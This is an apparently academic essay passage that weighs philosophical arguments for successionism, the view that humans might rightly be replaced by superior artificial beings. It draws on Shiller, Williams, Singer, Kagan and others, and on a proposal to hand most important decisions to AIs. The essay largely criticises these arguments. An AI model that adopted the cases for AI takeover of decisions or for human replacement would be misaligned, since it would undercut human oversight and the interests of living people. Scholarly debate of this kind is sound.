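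What the androids would have to inherit depends on what people hope will continue. Danaher names knowledge, art and the relief of suffering. When he explains Scheffler's view, he also mentions a person who spends a lifetime finding a cure for cancer, and whose work would lose some of its meaning if nobody remained to need it. But beings who can't get cancer wouldn't need a cure. They might also have little use for our cooking or our lullabies. Someone would also have to enjoy our books and argue about them, as people do now, rather than just store them.

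Danaher wants the offspring to have abilities within the human range or slightly above it, because beings drastically different from us might stop caring about our projects. This makes his argument hard to use in support of replacement by something far greater than us, since the further a successor surpasses us, the less likely it is to continue what we began.

### Gradual change and substitution

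Living people, the species and a way of life don't always survive together. The ancient Romans have descendants in Italy today, but the practice of sacrificing to Jupiter has died out. Danaher's androids might continue much of our way of life without being human. Cohen's principle applies most clearly to living people, and Frick's to humanity as a whole. Scheffler's argument leaves open which of these has to continue.

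Our way of life will change whatever we do, and so may the species. If each generation altered 1 per cent of the traits it inherited, only about 5 per cent of our present traits would be left after 300 generations, or about 9,000 years. Engineers might build beings today who share just as little with us. If the result is the same, it may seem strange to welcome the gradual change and resist the sudden one.

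Cohen's college suggests a way to tell them apart. He wanted All Souls to remain what it is, but that allows for some change. Pugh and colleagues note that the college has installed plumbing and electricity without losing its identity. A glass tower in the middle of the main quad would damage that identity, even if it were built very slowly. They call a change organic if it respects the value of what is already there, though they admit that this is hard to define. A gradual change isn't necessarily organic. Cohen himself imagined a man who gradually replaces his flesh with perfect artificial parts, and he found the scene "ghastly".

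Slow change has one advantage over substitution. Each generation brings up the next, so parents can pass on what they love, children can decide what to keep, and nobody is replaced by a stranger. But it can also lead people to give up something they would never have given up all at once, because each generation judges by standards that have already shifted. An artificial child who grew up in a human family might inherit more from us than our biological descendants will after 9,000 years.

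Danaher sees an advantage in designing a new being from scratch. Evolution has made the human body so intricate that altering it could easily injure someone, whereas the designer of a new being has no existing person to injure. This is a fair point about the risks to us, but if early versions of the new being could suffer, its designers might do a great deal of harm before they got it right.

The forest successionist proposed substituting plastic plants for real ones. A reader who took his side replied that forests can be improved. Loggers have cut down almost all the old forests of the eastern United States, and a fungus has nearly wiped out the American chestnut. The reader argued that if we regret the sudden changes that gave us today's woods, we shouldn't object to a sudden change that brought the great trees back. The reader would happily replace many poorer forests with a better one,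 though not all of them, since variety is valuable too.

Cohen could agree with much of this. Planting chestnuts in an existing wood is more like putting electricity into All Souls than like demolishing the college. Even clearing a poor wood might be justified, because a conservative accepts replacement when the gain is large enough. When asked what she liked about real plants, the walker in the parable made the mistake of listing qualities, which let the successionist offer more of each. She could have said that she liked this particular wood. The successionist would then have had to show that his forest was enough of an improvement to justify losing hers.

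## Loyalty to humans, and better by whose standard

One of G. A. Cohen's reasons for preserving human beings was that "they are us". Many philosophers think this is no reason at all, and they call acting on it speciesism, a form of discrimination much like racism.

### The charge of speciesism

Richard Ryder, a British psychologist, coined the word "speciesism" in the 1970s, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous. *Science and Speciesism* quotes Singer's definition, "a prejudice or attitude of bias" in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of others.

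Singer argues from the principle that equal interests deserve equal consideration. Jaquet, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, imagines a human called Hugh who gets exactly as much good from listening to Chopin as a pig called Pete gets from wallowing in mud. A speciesist would give Hugh's interest more weight because Hugh is human, but Singer thinks the two interests matter equally. He supports the principle with human equality. People differ in strength, intelligence and every other ability, so "all humans are equal" can't be a description of them. Singer takes it to mean that everyone's equal interests count equally, and he sees no reason to limit this to humans. Jaquet objects that a rule covering only humans would explain human equality just as well.

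The word "specieist" entered the debate about AI through a quarrel between Elon Musk and Google's Larry Page. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that they argued at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015. Page said that humans would eventually merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk answered that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist". The reporters spoke to two of the guests. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the argument at Musk's 2013 party instead, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*.

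Musk told the story again in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI exists because of that insult. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports a harsher exchange, which rests on Musk's word. He testified that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had replied that this would be fine as long as artificial intelligence survived.

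If Page did say it, Singer's principle doesn't support him. Equal consideration would give the same weight to equal interests, whether they belong to a human or an AI. Someone who doesn't mind if every human dies gives human interests no weight. To prefer the machines, Page would also have to claim that they would be better than us.

Musk's position doesn't require a low opinion of other minds either. *Slandering Speciesism* argues that people have thought being human is enough to have our moral status, but never that it is necessary. Audiences readily accept the aliens in a *Star Wars* cantina as moral equals.

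### Williams and the human prejudice

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to our species in *The Human Prejudice*. He begins with the old belief that human beings have a definite importance in the universe. Renaissance humanists thought this importance was very great. Bertrand Russell wrote as if it were tiny, although his friend Frank Ramsey said the size of the universe impressed him less. Williams thinks the humanists and Russell are both confused, because there is no test of cosmic importance for humans to pass or fail. If he is right, nobody can accept Richard Sutton's invitation to judge AI from "the point of view of the universe".

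Williams thinks we can favour humans while claiming only that they are more important *to us*. Critics object that "he's one of us" is also what a racist says. Williams answers that racists seldom relied on those words alone. When they had to justify themselves, they claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral. These claims were false and helped to keep the racists in power. "It's a human being" needs no such support. When we hear that people are in a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent they are.

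This difference is real, but it doesn't show that the preference is fair. A racist who gave up the false claims and simply said he preferred his own race would still be a racist. Williams admits that loyalty to humans could still be a prejudice despite the difference.

Williams also points out that other animals can't argue with us, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. A white man who thinks this is the only question about black people is already prejudiced. But an artificial successor could argue with us, so this part of the defence would not apply to it. Williams saw the problem and ends the essay by imagining intelligent aliens who come to Earth.

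Williams thinks that if the aliens want to eat us, we should defend ourselves, and that it would be crazy to debate their rights. Harder cases involve kind aliens. They might be so disgusting that we could never get used to them. Or they might be good at running peaceful societies and offer to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Humans would divide into collaborators and resisters. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species, which Williams argues is an intelligible ethical idea, much like a Basque separatist's loyalty to the Basques. We rely on this loyalty all the time without stating it, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to loyalty to its own species.

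In the last case, the aliens are benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted, and know our history well. They conclude that our prejudices are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will never improve until someone removes us. Williams doesn't say such aliens would have to conclude this, but he thinks people who accept only universal moral principles might have to agree with them. In his view, if these people hesitated, they could never be sure they weren't giving in to one more selfish prejudice. He thinks the only question left is then "Which side are you on?"

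Singer replied in the third edition of his textbook *Practical Ethics* (2011) that people ask "Whose side are you on?" in wars and ideological conflicts to make doubt look like treason, as Senator McCarthy's supporters did in the 1950s. He thinks the right answer is that you are on the side of whoever is doing what is right. He finds it far-fetched that a fair judge would see no alternative to removing humanity. But if there really were no other way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thinks we should set aside our instinctive loyalty to humans.

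Singer is right that the question can be a way of bullying people. His answer is also less shocking than it sounds, because an impartial judge would have to consider the rights of the people the aliens want to remove. Like Cohen's principle, loyalty to humanity is tested more clearly when nobody's rights are at stake, for example if the aliens merely persuaded people to stop having children. It is less obvious in that case that siding with the aliens would betray anyone.

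Williams also argues against utilitarians who appeal to an ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows about all the suffering in the world and cares about all of it equally. He says that if we felt all that suffering for even a moment, it would be an unendurable nightmare and we would want to annihilate the planet. This is a good reason not to judge the world by its suffering alone. But an observer who felt all the suffering could also feel all the joy, and then might not want to destroy anything.

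*Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a set of notes on the essay, raises a more general objection. Williams writes as if critics of speciesism had to take up the cosmic point of view, but it isn't clear why they would. People can judge from the human point of view that humans are not more important than other creatures, just as they can judge that humans are. So the absence of a cosmic point of view doesn't favour the resisters. The collaborators are human too, and they may be acting on values they have held all their lives.

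### Persons and those who could have been persons

Shelly Kagan used to accept Singer's charge that speciesism is a mere prejudice, but came to doubt it. In *What's wrong with speciesism?* (2016), he argues that Singer hasn't shown the charge to be true.

Jaquet explains that the difficulty lies in what "equal interests" means. If two interests are equal when they matter equally to the well-being of those who have them, the principle seems false, because an innocent prisoner's misery seems to matter more than the same misery in a prisoner who deserves to be there. If two interests are equal only when they are alike in every *morally relevant* way, the principle is hard to deny, but we can no longer use it to decide whether species is morally relevant. Singer chose the first meaning and replied that punishing the guilty deters crime. Jaquet answers that deterrence explains why we should punish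 people, but not why the suffering they deserve would matter less.

Jaquet still thinks that speciesism is wrong, for a simpler reason. Membership of a species is merely biological, like eye colour, and merely biological differences don't affect how much someone's interests count. In an old science fiction story, "The Teacher from Mars", the teacher thinks and feels exactly as a human does, but his students on Earth torment him because he has a different kind of body. If they are wrong to do so, it would presumably also be wrong to discount a mind's interests because it runs on silicon. But this argument shows only that the interests of successors who differ from us in nothing except their bodies would count equally with ours. It doesn't cover successors with superior minds, which are the kind successionists envisage.

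Kagan thinks that most of us aren't speciesists. According to *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, he used Superman as an example in a lecture. Superman belongs to another species, and nobody thinks he matters less because of it. Kagan suggests that we care whether someone is a person, meaning a self-conscious and at least minimally rational being.

Some humans with severe cognitive disabilities aren't persons in this sense, yet most people think they matter more than animals with similar minds. Kagan's explanation is that these humans *could have been* persons if their early development had gone differently, whereas a pig could not. He calls this view modal personism, because philosophers use "modal" for claims about what is possible. He isn't confident that anyone can defend the view adequately.

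McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'*, asks why a possibility that someone has lost should count for more than one that is still open. A baby born without most of its brain could have been a person, while a healthy newborn still can become one, and it is impossible to believe that the healthy baby matters less. But if Kagan counts everyone who can still become a person, he may have to include some animals. Suppose scientists could insert genes that made new tissue grow in a dog's brain, so that over several years the dog became a person. The dog too would then have been a potential person. DeGrazia, quoted in BioEdge (2025), doubts that lost possibilities confer status at all. We may regret that someone never became a person, but that isn't clearly a reason to give them a higher status than their actual characteristics do.

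Modal personism gives humans no advantage over artificial persons. A self-conscious, rational AI would count for the same reason Superman does. If McMahan's dog has a special status because it could become a person, a simple artificial mind with feelings might have that status too, since engineers can alter a simple program more easily than surgeons can alter a brain.

### Preferring one's own kind

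In a forum post, Nina Panickssery objects to successionism because she prefers her own kind, as biology has led her to. She doesn't try to show that humans are worth more than AIs, and she agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required a biological body. She also prefers her relatives to randomly chosen people with similar traits, and she wouldn't agree to have her family killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. She thinks successionists go wrong by denying this preference altogether.

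Her view allows for a great deal of improvement if it is very gradual and each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, as when our ape ancestors became human. She contrasts this with a case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas eventually become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Even if the llamas are better than the chimpanzees were, the chimpanzees have no descendants, and they had every reason to object.

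Biology also gives people an urge to hurt their rivals, which most of us try to resist, so having a preference is different from endorsing it. But people who love their families usually endorse that love when they think about it, and they can keep it without giving up anything else they value. The same may be true of people who want humanity to continue.

The loyalty people feel within families may not be about biology. Jaquet imagines a parent with one biological and one adopted child, and argues that the parent would be wrong to care less about the adopted child's interests. In his view, what matters is taking responsibility for a child and bonding with it, not sharing its genes. This makes the family a better model for our ties to the people we live with than for our ties to a whole species. Such ties could also extend to an AI that grew up in a human household. But we have no such ties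 to successors nobody has built yet, so on this account we have no reason to love them as much as our children.

Philosophers call it partiality when we give extra weight to our own family, group or kind. Most of them accept that it is sometimes permissible, but it doesn't show that the people we favour matter more. Jaquet gives the example of a father, Jim, and his daughter, Jill. Jim owes Jill special care, but her interests aren't more important than those of the girl next door, whose own father owes her the same care. Likewise, humans might owe one another special consideration without having a higher moral status than anyone else. Jaquet calls this view "indexical speciesism". ("Indexical" words, such as "my" and "our", change what they refer to depending on who is speaking.)

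An AI could also appeal to loyalty to its own kind. Suppose a fire threatens ten humans and twelve AIs, all with an equal interest in surviving, and a rescuer can save only one of the groups. If rescuers may count their own kind one and a half times, a human rescuer will save the humans (15 to 12) and an AI rescuer will save the AIs (18 to 10). Neither does anything wrong, but their scores don't show which group's survival would be better. A rescuer with no ties to either group would presumably save the twelve AIs.

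Panickssery accepts the symmetry in the case of families. She would find it strange to tell other people to prefer her family to their own, and she hopes everyone can agree on a right to prefer their own. Between humans and AIs, that agreement might mean living side by side, but it wouldn't settle what to do if only one group could survive.

The symmetry matters less before the successors exist. Two fathers whose daughters are drowning have equal and opposite claims, but a man deciding whether to have a second child doesn't face a rival claim from a child he hasn't conceived. Until the successors are built, humans can decide, out of loyalty to their own kind, not to build them, without overriding anyone else's loyalty. Once the successors exist, there would be limits to what humans could do out of loyalty to each other. A father may pay for his own daughter's education rather than a stranger's,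 but he may not take a stranger's kidney to save her. Similarly, the right to refuse to make way for artificial minds wouldn't give humans the right to enslave or destroy them.

### Good, good of a kind and good for someone

A person who is partial to humans can admit that something else is better. Some philosophers doubt whether that admission means anything.

G. E. Moore thought that things could be good, full stop. On his view, "X is better than humans" is a complete claim, and it is true if X has more of this goodness than we do. Its truth doesn't depend on who makes the comparison or whether anyone benefits.

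Peter Geach rejected such claims in "Good and Evil" (1956). Someone can see that a distant bird is red without knowing that it is a bird. But a big flea isn't a big animal, so to understand "big" we need to know what kind of thing it describes. Geach thought that "good" works like "big". If he is right, "X is better than humans" is incomplete until we know what X is supposed to be better *as*.

The example doesn't quite prove this, because we can compare sizes across kinds. A small elephant is bigger than a big flea. A successionist could say that "better" works like "bigger", and that humans and AIs can have different amounts of goodness. But size is a single quantity that we can measure in both animals. A knife is good because it is sharp, and a nurse is good because they are skilled and kind, and there may be no common quantity of goodness in the two. Successionists have to show that value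 is more like size than like the goodness of knives and nurses.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Goodness and Advice* (2001), allowed for more ways of being good than Geach did. She held that a thing can be good for someone, good at something or good to use for some purpose, but denied that anything could be just plain good. If someone told her that AIs were better than humans, she would have to ask in what way. They might be better at chess, better for wildlife or better company, and all of these could be true without giving us a reason to replace anyone. Thomson raised the same doubt about calling one world better than another, so her objection would also apply to the claim that a world of successors would be better.

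If "better" means better *for* someone, the successionist also has to find someone who benefits. As Nebel argued, successors would lose nothing if we never built them, while replacement would be bad for the humans who wanted to go on living or have descendants.

Moore rejected this approach. He argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that "my own good" can mean only that something I have is good, or that it is good that I have it, so "good for" depends on what is simply good. That seems too quick, since it makes sense to say that a bribe was good for the official who took it and bad in every other way. Derek Parfit gave a stronger reason to think that some things are good or bad without being good or bad for anyone. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a country that uses up its natural resources. Over the generations, this policy changes who meets and has children with whom, until everyone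 alive is someone who would not otherwise have existed. Their lives are worth living, but much poorer than the lives of the people who would have existed under a different policy. The policy isn't worse for any of them, yet its result seems worse.

If Parfit is right, one world can be better than another without being better for anyone. But his example is about how well lives go, not the worth of the beings who live them.

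### Whether the standard is ours

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, just as the Earth went round the Sun when most people believed the opposite. If realism is correct, all of humanity could be wrong about its own worth. Ginevra Davis seems to have something like this in mind when she hopes that AI will find universal values we haven't discovered.

But realism doesn't tell us which moral claims are true. It might be an objective truth that all persons are equal, that people may favour their own kind, or that we should preserve valuable things. We could also be valuing humanity too little. A realist successionist still has to argue for each step from the claim that humans have value to the conclusion that something better should replace us.

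Anti-realists think values depend on the attitudes of those who hold them. On this view, people who want humanity to continue haven't overlooked a fact. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel asks "more valuable to whom?" in response to the claim that a more valuable species could take our place. She argues that value is always value to someone, "and we're valuable to us".

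It doesn't follow that we have to value ourselves most. People care about many things other than themselves, such as rainforests they will never visit. Somebody who cares about joy, wisdom and kindness wherever they occur may decide that certain successors would have more of them than humans do. Samuel met a researcher from a major AI company who told her that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on. His reason may be poor, but he was appealing to a human value. If anti-realism is true, successionists can't claim that their values hold independently of what anyone cares about, but they can still appeal to what people already care about.

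Williams can reply that if we admire reason and self-awareness because our own lives depend on them, ranking a successor above us for having more of them applies a human standard, just as loyalty to humans does. We then have to decide between two of our own values, neither of which has a basis outside what humans value. Someone who cares only about these qualities might prefer the successor, but someone who also cares about particular people and places need not. An anti-realist can ask both people to think harder about what they value but can't promise that they will agree.

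Even a realist faces a similar problem about reasons. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who objects that Williams relies on a disputed theory, internalism. It holds that you have a reason to do something only if it connects with something you already care about. If internalism is right, some people might have no reason to make way for successors, even if those successors were proven to be better. Otherwise, people can have reasons to do things that don't connect with anything they care about.

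### Moral truths we might not like

AI could make this a practical problem by discovering moral truths that humans find strange or repellent. The utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog discusses this possibility in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a guest post written as a visiting scholar at Forethought. He argues that we should eventually let AIs make most important decisions, once tests show that they are trustworthy and good at philosophy. His proposal concerns who should be in charge, and it would allow humans to go on living.

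One of his examples comes from population ethics. AIs might conclude that the best possible future contains an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living, because their combined well-being would be greater than that of a smaller, happier population. Most people would be horrified. They might say they care about particular things, such as their children or the environment, and not about "the good, whatever it turns out to be".

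Bentham's Bulldog replies that we have reason to pursue what we would want if we knew more and thought more carefully. For example, you have a reason not to drink something poisoned even if you don't know it's poisoned, because you wouldn't want to drink it if you knew. He argues that if there are objective values, our wiser selves would care about them, so we should care about them now.

The poison example is convincing because you already want to stay alive, and learning more changes only your opinion of the drink. Unlike any fact about the drink, a discovery that humanity should make way for something else could conflict with what you want most. Bentham's Bulldog partly settles the matter by definition, since he takes a true moral claim to describe something you should care about. If a theory says there are moral facts but no deep reason to follow them, he treats it as if it contained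 no moral truths to discover.

If there are no objective values, he wants AIs to work out a compromise between the values that humans would hold after reflection, and he suggests a kind of parliament for this. Suppose that half of humanity would end up wanting as much total well-being as possible, 30 per cent would think that only benefits to particular people matter, and 20 per cent would think that a new life improves the world only if it is good enough. The AIs would then decide as if these views held seats in those proportions. Someone devoted to human survival could have a vote but might be outvoted.

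Anthropic's published principles for its AI model Claude, which he quotes with approval, also allow for both possibilities. The company hopes Claude will act on a true, universal ethics if there is one. If there isn't, it hopes Claude will follow any consensus that humanity's moral traditions would grow into, or, if there is no such consensus, the ideals in the document itself.

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that we can't avoid a future with strange values, because human values will change enormously over enough time, whoever is in charge. We could prevent this only by fixing today's values in place, which would be like the ancient Egyptians forcing theirs on every later society. This is a good argument against freezing morality, but the Egyptians' descendants could argue with their parents and change their minds over many generations, and humans still existed afterward. A person can welcome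 that kind of change and still reject replacing humans, since no humans would be left to reconsider the decision.

We would also have to know that the AIs had found a moral truth rather than made a clever mistake. Bentham's Bulldog suggests first testing how good they are at philosophy, perhaps by having professional philosophers compare them with the best humans, and then asking them. Philosophers can spot a bad argument, but he points out that they haven't agreed on the hardest questions after spending their lives on them, so they could check an AI's reasoning more easily than its conclusion. If a long and apparently faultless argument concluded that humans should no longer exist, a reader who found that incredible would have some reason to suspect one of the premises.

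## From better beings to making way for them

In his paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), Derek Shiller argues that once we can build artificial creatures whose lives go much better than ours, we should bring about our own extinction so that they can have the resources we use. He adds that sceptics may read the paper as a reductio, an argument that shows at least one of its premises is false because together they lead to an unacceptable conclusion.

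Shiller claims that these creatures' lives would contain more good than human lives, and that this gives us a reason to make way for them. He doesn't claim that they would have a higher moral status than people. His argument uses step 6, the premise that we have reason to bring about what is more valuable, and reaches a version of step 8, the conclusion that replacing humans is acceptable or even required.

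### Shiller's premises

Shiller assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally. They could be conscious, fall in love, write novels full of self-doubt and enjoy a beautiful theorem. He knows that the claim about consciousness is controversial and doesn't try to prove it. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out our defects, because a designer wouldn't have to copy them. We ache, age and die, want things we can't have and treat one another cruelly because evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive, whether or not it made them happy.

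He adds to these the Future Beneficence Principle, that we should make the lives of those who come after us much better whenever we would lose little by comparison, even if our choice changes who will exist. He derives it from a principle that more people accept, the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, that we must not make ourselves better off when future generations would lose far more than we gain. Anyone who thinks it wrong to keep heating the planet for profit probably believes something like the nonmaleficence principle.

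Shiller thinks people who accept the duty not to harm future generations can't easily reject the duty to benefit them. They might say that a polluter does something to future people, while someone who refuses to make sacrifices merely allows their lives to be worse than they could have been. Shiller is suspicious of this distinction. He thinks it seems important partly because we confuse it with the difference between intending harm and only foreseeing it, and neither of his principles is about intentions.

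They might say instead that lowering well-being is wrong but failing to raise it is not. Shiller's answer depends on a puzzle about who will exist.

### The non-identity problem

If your parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Large policies also change who exists, as in Derek Parfit's example of a country that uses up its natural resources. Suppose the country burns all its coal instead of saving some. Two centuries later, a girl called Ada grows up there, with a life that is hard but worth living. If the country had saved some coal, Ada's parents would never have met, and another girl, Beth, would have been born and had a much easier life. Burning the coal wasn't worse for Ada, who would not otherwise have existed, or for Beth, who was never born.

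The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* traces the problem to the "person-affecting" intuition that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. That intuition conflicts with the belief that burning the coal was wrong, at least if Ada's life is worth having.

Shiller still believes that burning the coal was wrong. Since it didn't make Ada worse off, the reason against it must be that the country chose a lower level of well-being when it could have chosen a higher one. If so, the reason not to lower well-being is also a reason to raise it, since both favour Beth's life over Ada's. And if it doesn't matter that Ada and Beth are different people, perhaps it also doesn't matter that a human child and an artificial one would be different beings.

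He also argues that we couldn't make sensible policy if only harms counted. Almost any decision that shapes the distant future will do some harm and some good. We couldn't build a new railway that would make millions of people better off, because a few would die in accidents.

We can still accept the duty not to harm while resisting the duty to benefit. Seana Shiffrin argued in 1999 that we can wrong people even when we leave them better off overall. She imagined a rich man who drops gold bars from a plane onto an island, where one of them breaks a man's arm. The injured man ends up richer and may be glad of it, but he can still complain about the arm. Similarly, if smoke from the coal gives Ada asthma, she can complain about the asthma although she owes her existence to the coal. But if nobody builds a successor, it suffers no such harm, so it has nothing to complain about.

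Shiffrin's approach explains less if Ada is healthy but much poorer than Beth would have been. Shiller can also say that the approach allows a weaker version of his own conclusion, because someone who gives harms more weight than benefits can still give benefits some weight. So he has a fair case that we have some reason to prefer better future lives, but he hasn't shown that it is as strong as our reason not to ruin the climate.

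### Choosing the best child

Shiller finds support in medical ethics. Under Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, a couple should select, of the children they could have, the one they can expect to have the best life. Savulescu was thinking of couples who can test several embryos in a fertility clinic. Shiller extends the idea to the choice between a human child and an artificial one. He thinks that if the artificial child would have the better life, it doesn't matter that it is made of silicon.

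The principle is weaker than this use of it suggests. In *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance of the best life*, Savulescu and Kahane (2009) apply it to couples who have already decided to have a child, and say that they have a "significant moral reason" to choose well. Their *Understanding procreative beneficence* compares its force to that of telling parents to give their child the best education. Parents who choose the second-best school because it is closer to home have rarely done anything wrong. In *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, Sparrow (2007) accuses Savulescu of sliding from the claim that parents have some reason to want the best child to the claim that they must try to produce one.

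Savulescu and Kahane also concede that one of the two best objections to their principle is that it relies on impersonal reasons, which don't depend on anyone being better or worse off. Shiller relies on impersonal reasons too, so he can't use the principle to answer someone who doubts that such reasons exist.

Balistreri (2024), in *Why Should We Build Artificial People?*, agrees that the principle would eventually leave the world to machines, and rejects it partly for that reason. He also thinks it is too demanding for parents, whose own happiness matters too. He prefers a principle of parental responsibility, which requires parents to give a child a good life but not the best possible one. A human child could have a good life even if artificial children had better ones.

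But Balistreri sees a danger in his own principle. Machines might take over the most important jobs and public offices until humans could no longer hope for a satisfying life. Responsible parents would then have a reason to prefer an artificial child after all. This is possible, but it would be an odd argument for replacing us, because we would have allowed the very conditions used to justify it. If machines would make good human lives impossible, that is a reason to be careful about how many we build and what we let them take over.

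### The thesis and its limits

Shiller concludes that once we can design creatures whose lives are significantly better than ours and who use resources more efficiently, we should engineer the extinction of the human race and give those creatures our land, energy and raw materials. This conclusion is called the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

Shiller's proposal is less sinister than the word "engineer" suggests. He rejects imposing the change on people against their wishes, and he isn't asking anyone to commit suicide. One generation could have artificial offspring instead of human ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and a population of eight billion would fall to zero after about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years.

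Shiller also leaves open whether we have an obligation to replace ourselves, and he wouldn't stop anyone from having children. He concludes only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". That is stronger than calling replacement acceptable, but weaker than calling it required. Giving a kidney to a stranger, for example, is good and decent, but people who don't do it aren't doing anything wrong.

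The condition that the burden on the living must be small may matter more than any of these. Shiller says that the last humans need not be lonely, since they would have one another and their artificial progeny. That is some comfort, but many people want children of their own more than almost anything else, and would find it a great sacrifice not to have them. Others would suffer from knowing that humanity was coming to an end, as Samuel Scheffler predicts. If the burden is large, the Future Beneficence Principle doesn't apply.

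### Three objections and Shiller's replies

Perhaps imperfections make our lives better, because a life without obstacles would be happy but shallow. Shiller agrees that overcoming difficulties is valuable and that it may require a real chance of failure. But it would be extraordinary luck if humans had exactly the right amount of misery. Parents don't teach their children to waste money so that the children will appreciate solvency later. If some weakness does improve a life, designers could give it to their creations, whether it is a limited lifespan, a gambling problem or insecurities that ruin most of their romantic relationships.

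This is a good reply if the question is only how well a life can go. It is less attractive as a plan, because deliberately giving someone a gambling problem seems a terrible thing to do to them, whatever depth it adds. Balistreri objects to programming an artificial person's values at all, because it takes away their freedom to choose their own life. He would bring them up as we bring up children, who can later reject what their parents taught them. But children don't choose their genes, and a designed character seems no worse than an inherited one as long as the person can question and change it.

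Another objection is that we could improve humans instead of replacing them. Shiller replies that it will probably be easier to start from scratch than to repair bodies that nobody designed for repair. Our traits depend on complicated interactions between genes and environment, so removing one fault may cause another. Even perfected humans would still need food, farmland and living space.

The difficulty of fixing human flaws is a weak reason to replace us. Even if a cure for ageing came a century after the first happy machines, the people alive then would still want it, and it would benefit someone who already existed. Shiller's point about resources is harder to answer because it would apply to healthy humans too.

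The last objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do, even if our lives aren't the best. Shiller accepts that something of value would be lost if identical happy machines covered the Earth. But he thinks that artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than humans do, and that humans have been a disaster for natural diversity. It may also be unfair to create beings who will be worse off just to make the world more varied. He also says we could keep a "token number" of humans in small communities.

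That last reply is a large concession, because humanity hasn't gone extinct if a few human villages remain. Shiller's concern for nature is also less firm than it looks. He suggests that a well-off artificial population could use part of the Earth and return the rest to its natural state. But in a footnote he says it is about equally plausible that we should go further, eradicating all animal life and using the resources for artificial creatures, because wild animals suffer so much.

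Shiller ends with three ways a sceptic could resist his argument. The first is to deny that we can create artificial minds, or that we could ever know we had. He finds this reasonable but risky, because better science might prove the sceptic wrong and leave them with no answer to the moral question. The second is to say that we owe little to future generations, which he calls an extreme view with few supporters. The third is to hold that something about human value is irreplaceable. The only candidate he names here is naturalness, which he dismisses as ad hoc. He doesn't consider G. A. Cohen's idea that valuable things deserve to survive as the particular things they are. This is a more serious candidate because it also covers paintings and colleges, and was not invented to defend humans against replacement by machines.

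### Making people happy and making happy people

Many philosophers think we have strong reasons to make existing people happy but no reason to create new happy people. Suppose a hospital can either cure a woman, who would then live another ten contented years, or pay for fertility treatment that would produce a child who lives 80 equally contented years. If each contented year counts as 5 units of welfare, the cure adds 50 units and the treatment adds 400. Most people would still cure the woman, because she already exists and would lose those ten years if the hospital turned her away.

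This doesn't immediately refute Shiller. If there will be a next generation anyway, he can ask which one it should be, and you can prefer the happier one without believing that more happy lives are always better. Similarly, a couple who are going to have a child have a reason to wait until the mother recovers from an illness that could harm the baby, even if they had no duty to have a child at all.

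But the hospital case does limit what Shiller's reason can outweigh. Living people have interests in having families, in finishing their work and in what becomes of the communities they belong to. If these interests count for more than the welfare of creatures nobody has made, a successionist can't win simply by pointing to a large total on the other side. (Theories on which only effects on particular people can make an outcome better or worse go further still.)

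### Promoting value and respecting it

Step 6 assumes that the right response to value is to bring about more of it. In 1991 the philosopher Philip Pettit called this promoting a value, as opposed to honouring it. Someone who promotes peace will fight a war if it prevents two others, while a pacifist who honours peace will refuse to fight even if more war results. Pettit favours promoting values, partly because this view is simpler. Nearly everyone agrees that we should promote some values, so those who think we should honour other values have to explain why they need a second kind of response.

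In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson argues that we value things in many different ways. We love our friends, respect strangers, admire paintings and use tools, and it would be a mistake to treat a friend as we treat a tool. She thinks states of affairs usually matter because the people, animals and things in them matter. For example, you want a friend to recover because you care about her. If Anderson is right, asking which world has more value in it is a poor place to start. Valuing a successor properly would mean treating it well once it existed, rather than making as many successors as possible.

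Johann Frick similarly says that we can cherish and protect what has final value without wanting more instances of it. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, sees a difficulty. We can preserve the Great Sphinx without building more sphinxes, but humans die. If we are respecting individual humans, and respect never requires us to make more of them, we could respect every one and still let the species end. She compares humanity to a forest, which survives only if people keep planting trees, though they don't have to plant more forests. So Frick's view does require as many new humans as humanity needs to survive, and the value has to belong to humanity as a whole.

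Respect rules out killing people for the sake of a better population. It is a weaker objection to replacement if everyone freely decides to have no children, because nobody has treated anyone with contempt.

Being more valuable than you would not give another being a right to your life or to what you need to live. In "A Defense of Abortion" (1971), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined that you wake up in a hospital connected to a famous violinist, who will die unless he uses your kidneys for nine months. It would be kind to stay connected, but she argued that he has no right to your kidneys. It is hard to believe that becoming an even better violinist would give him that right.

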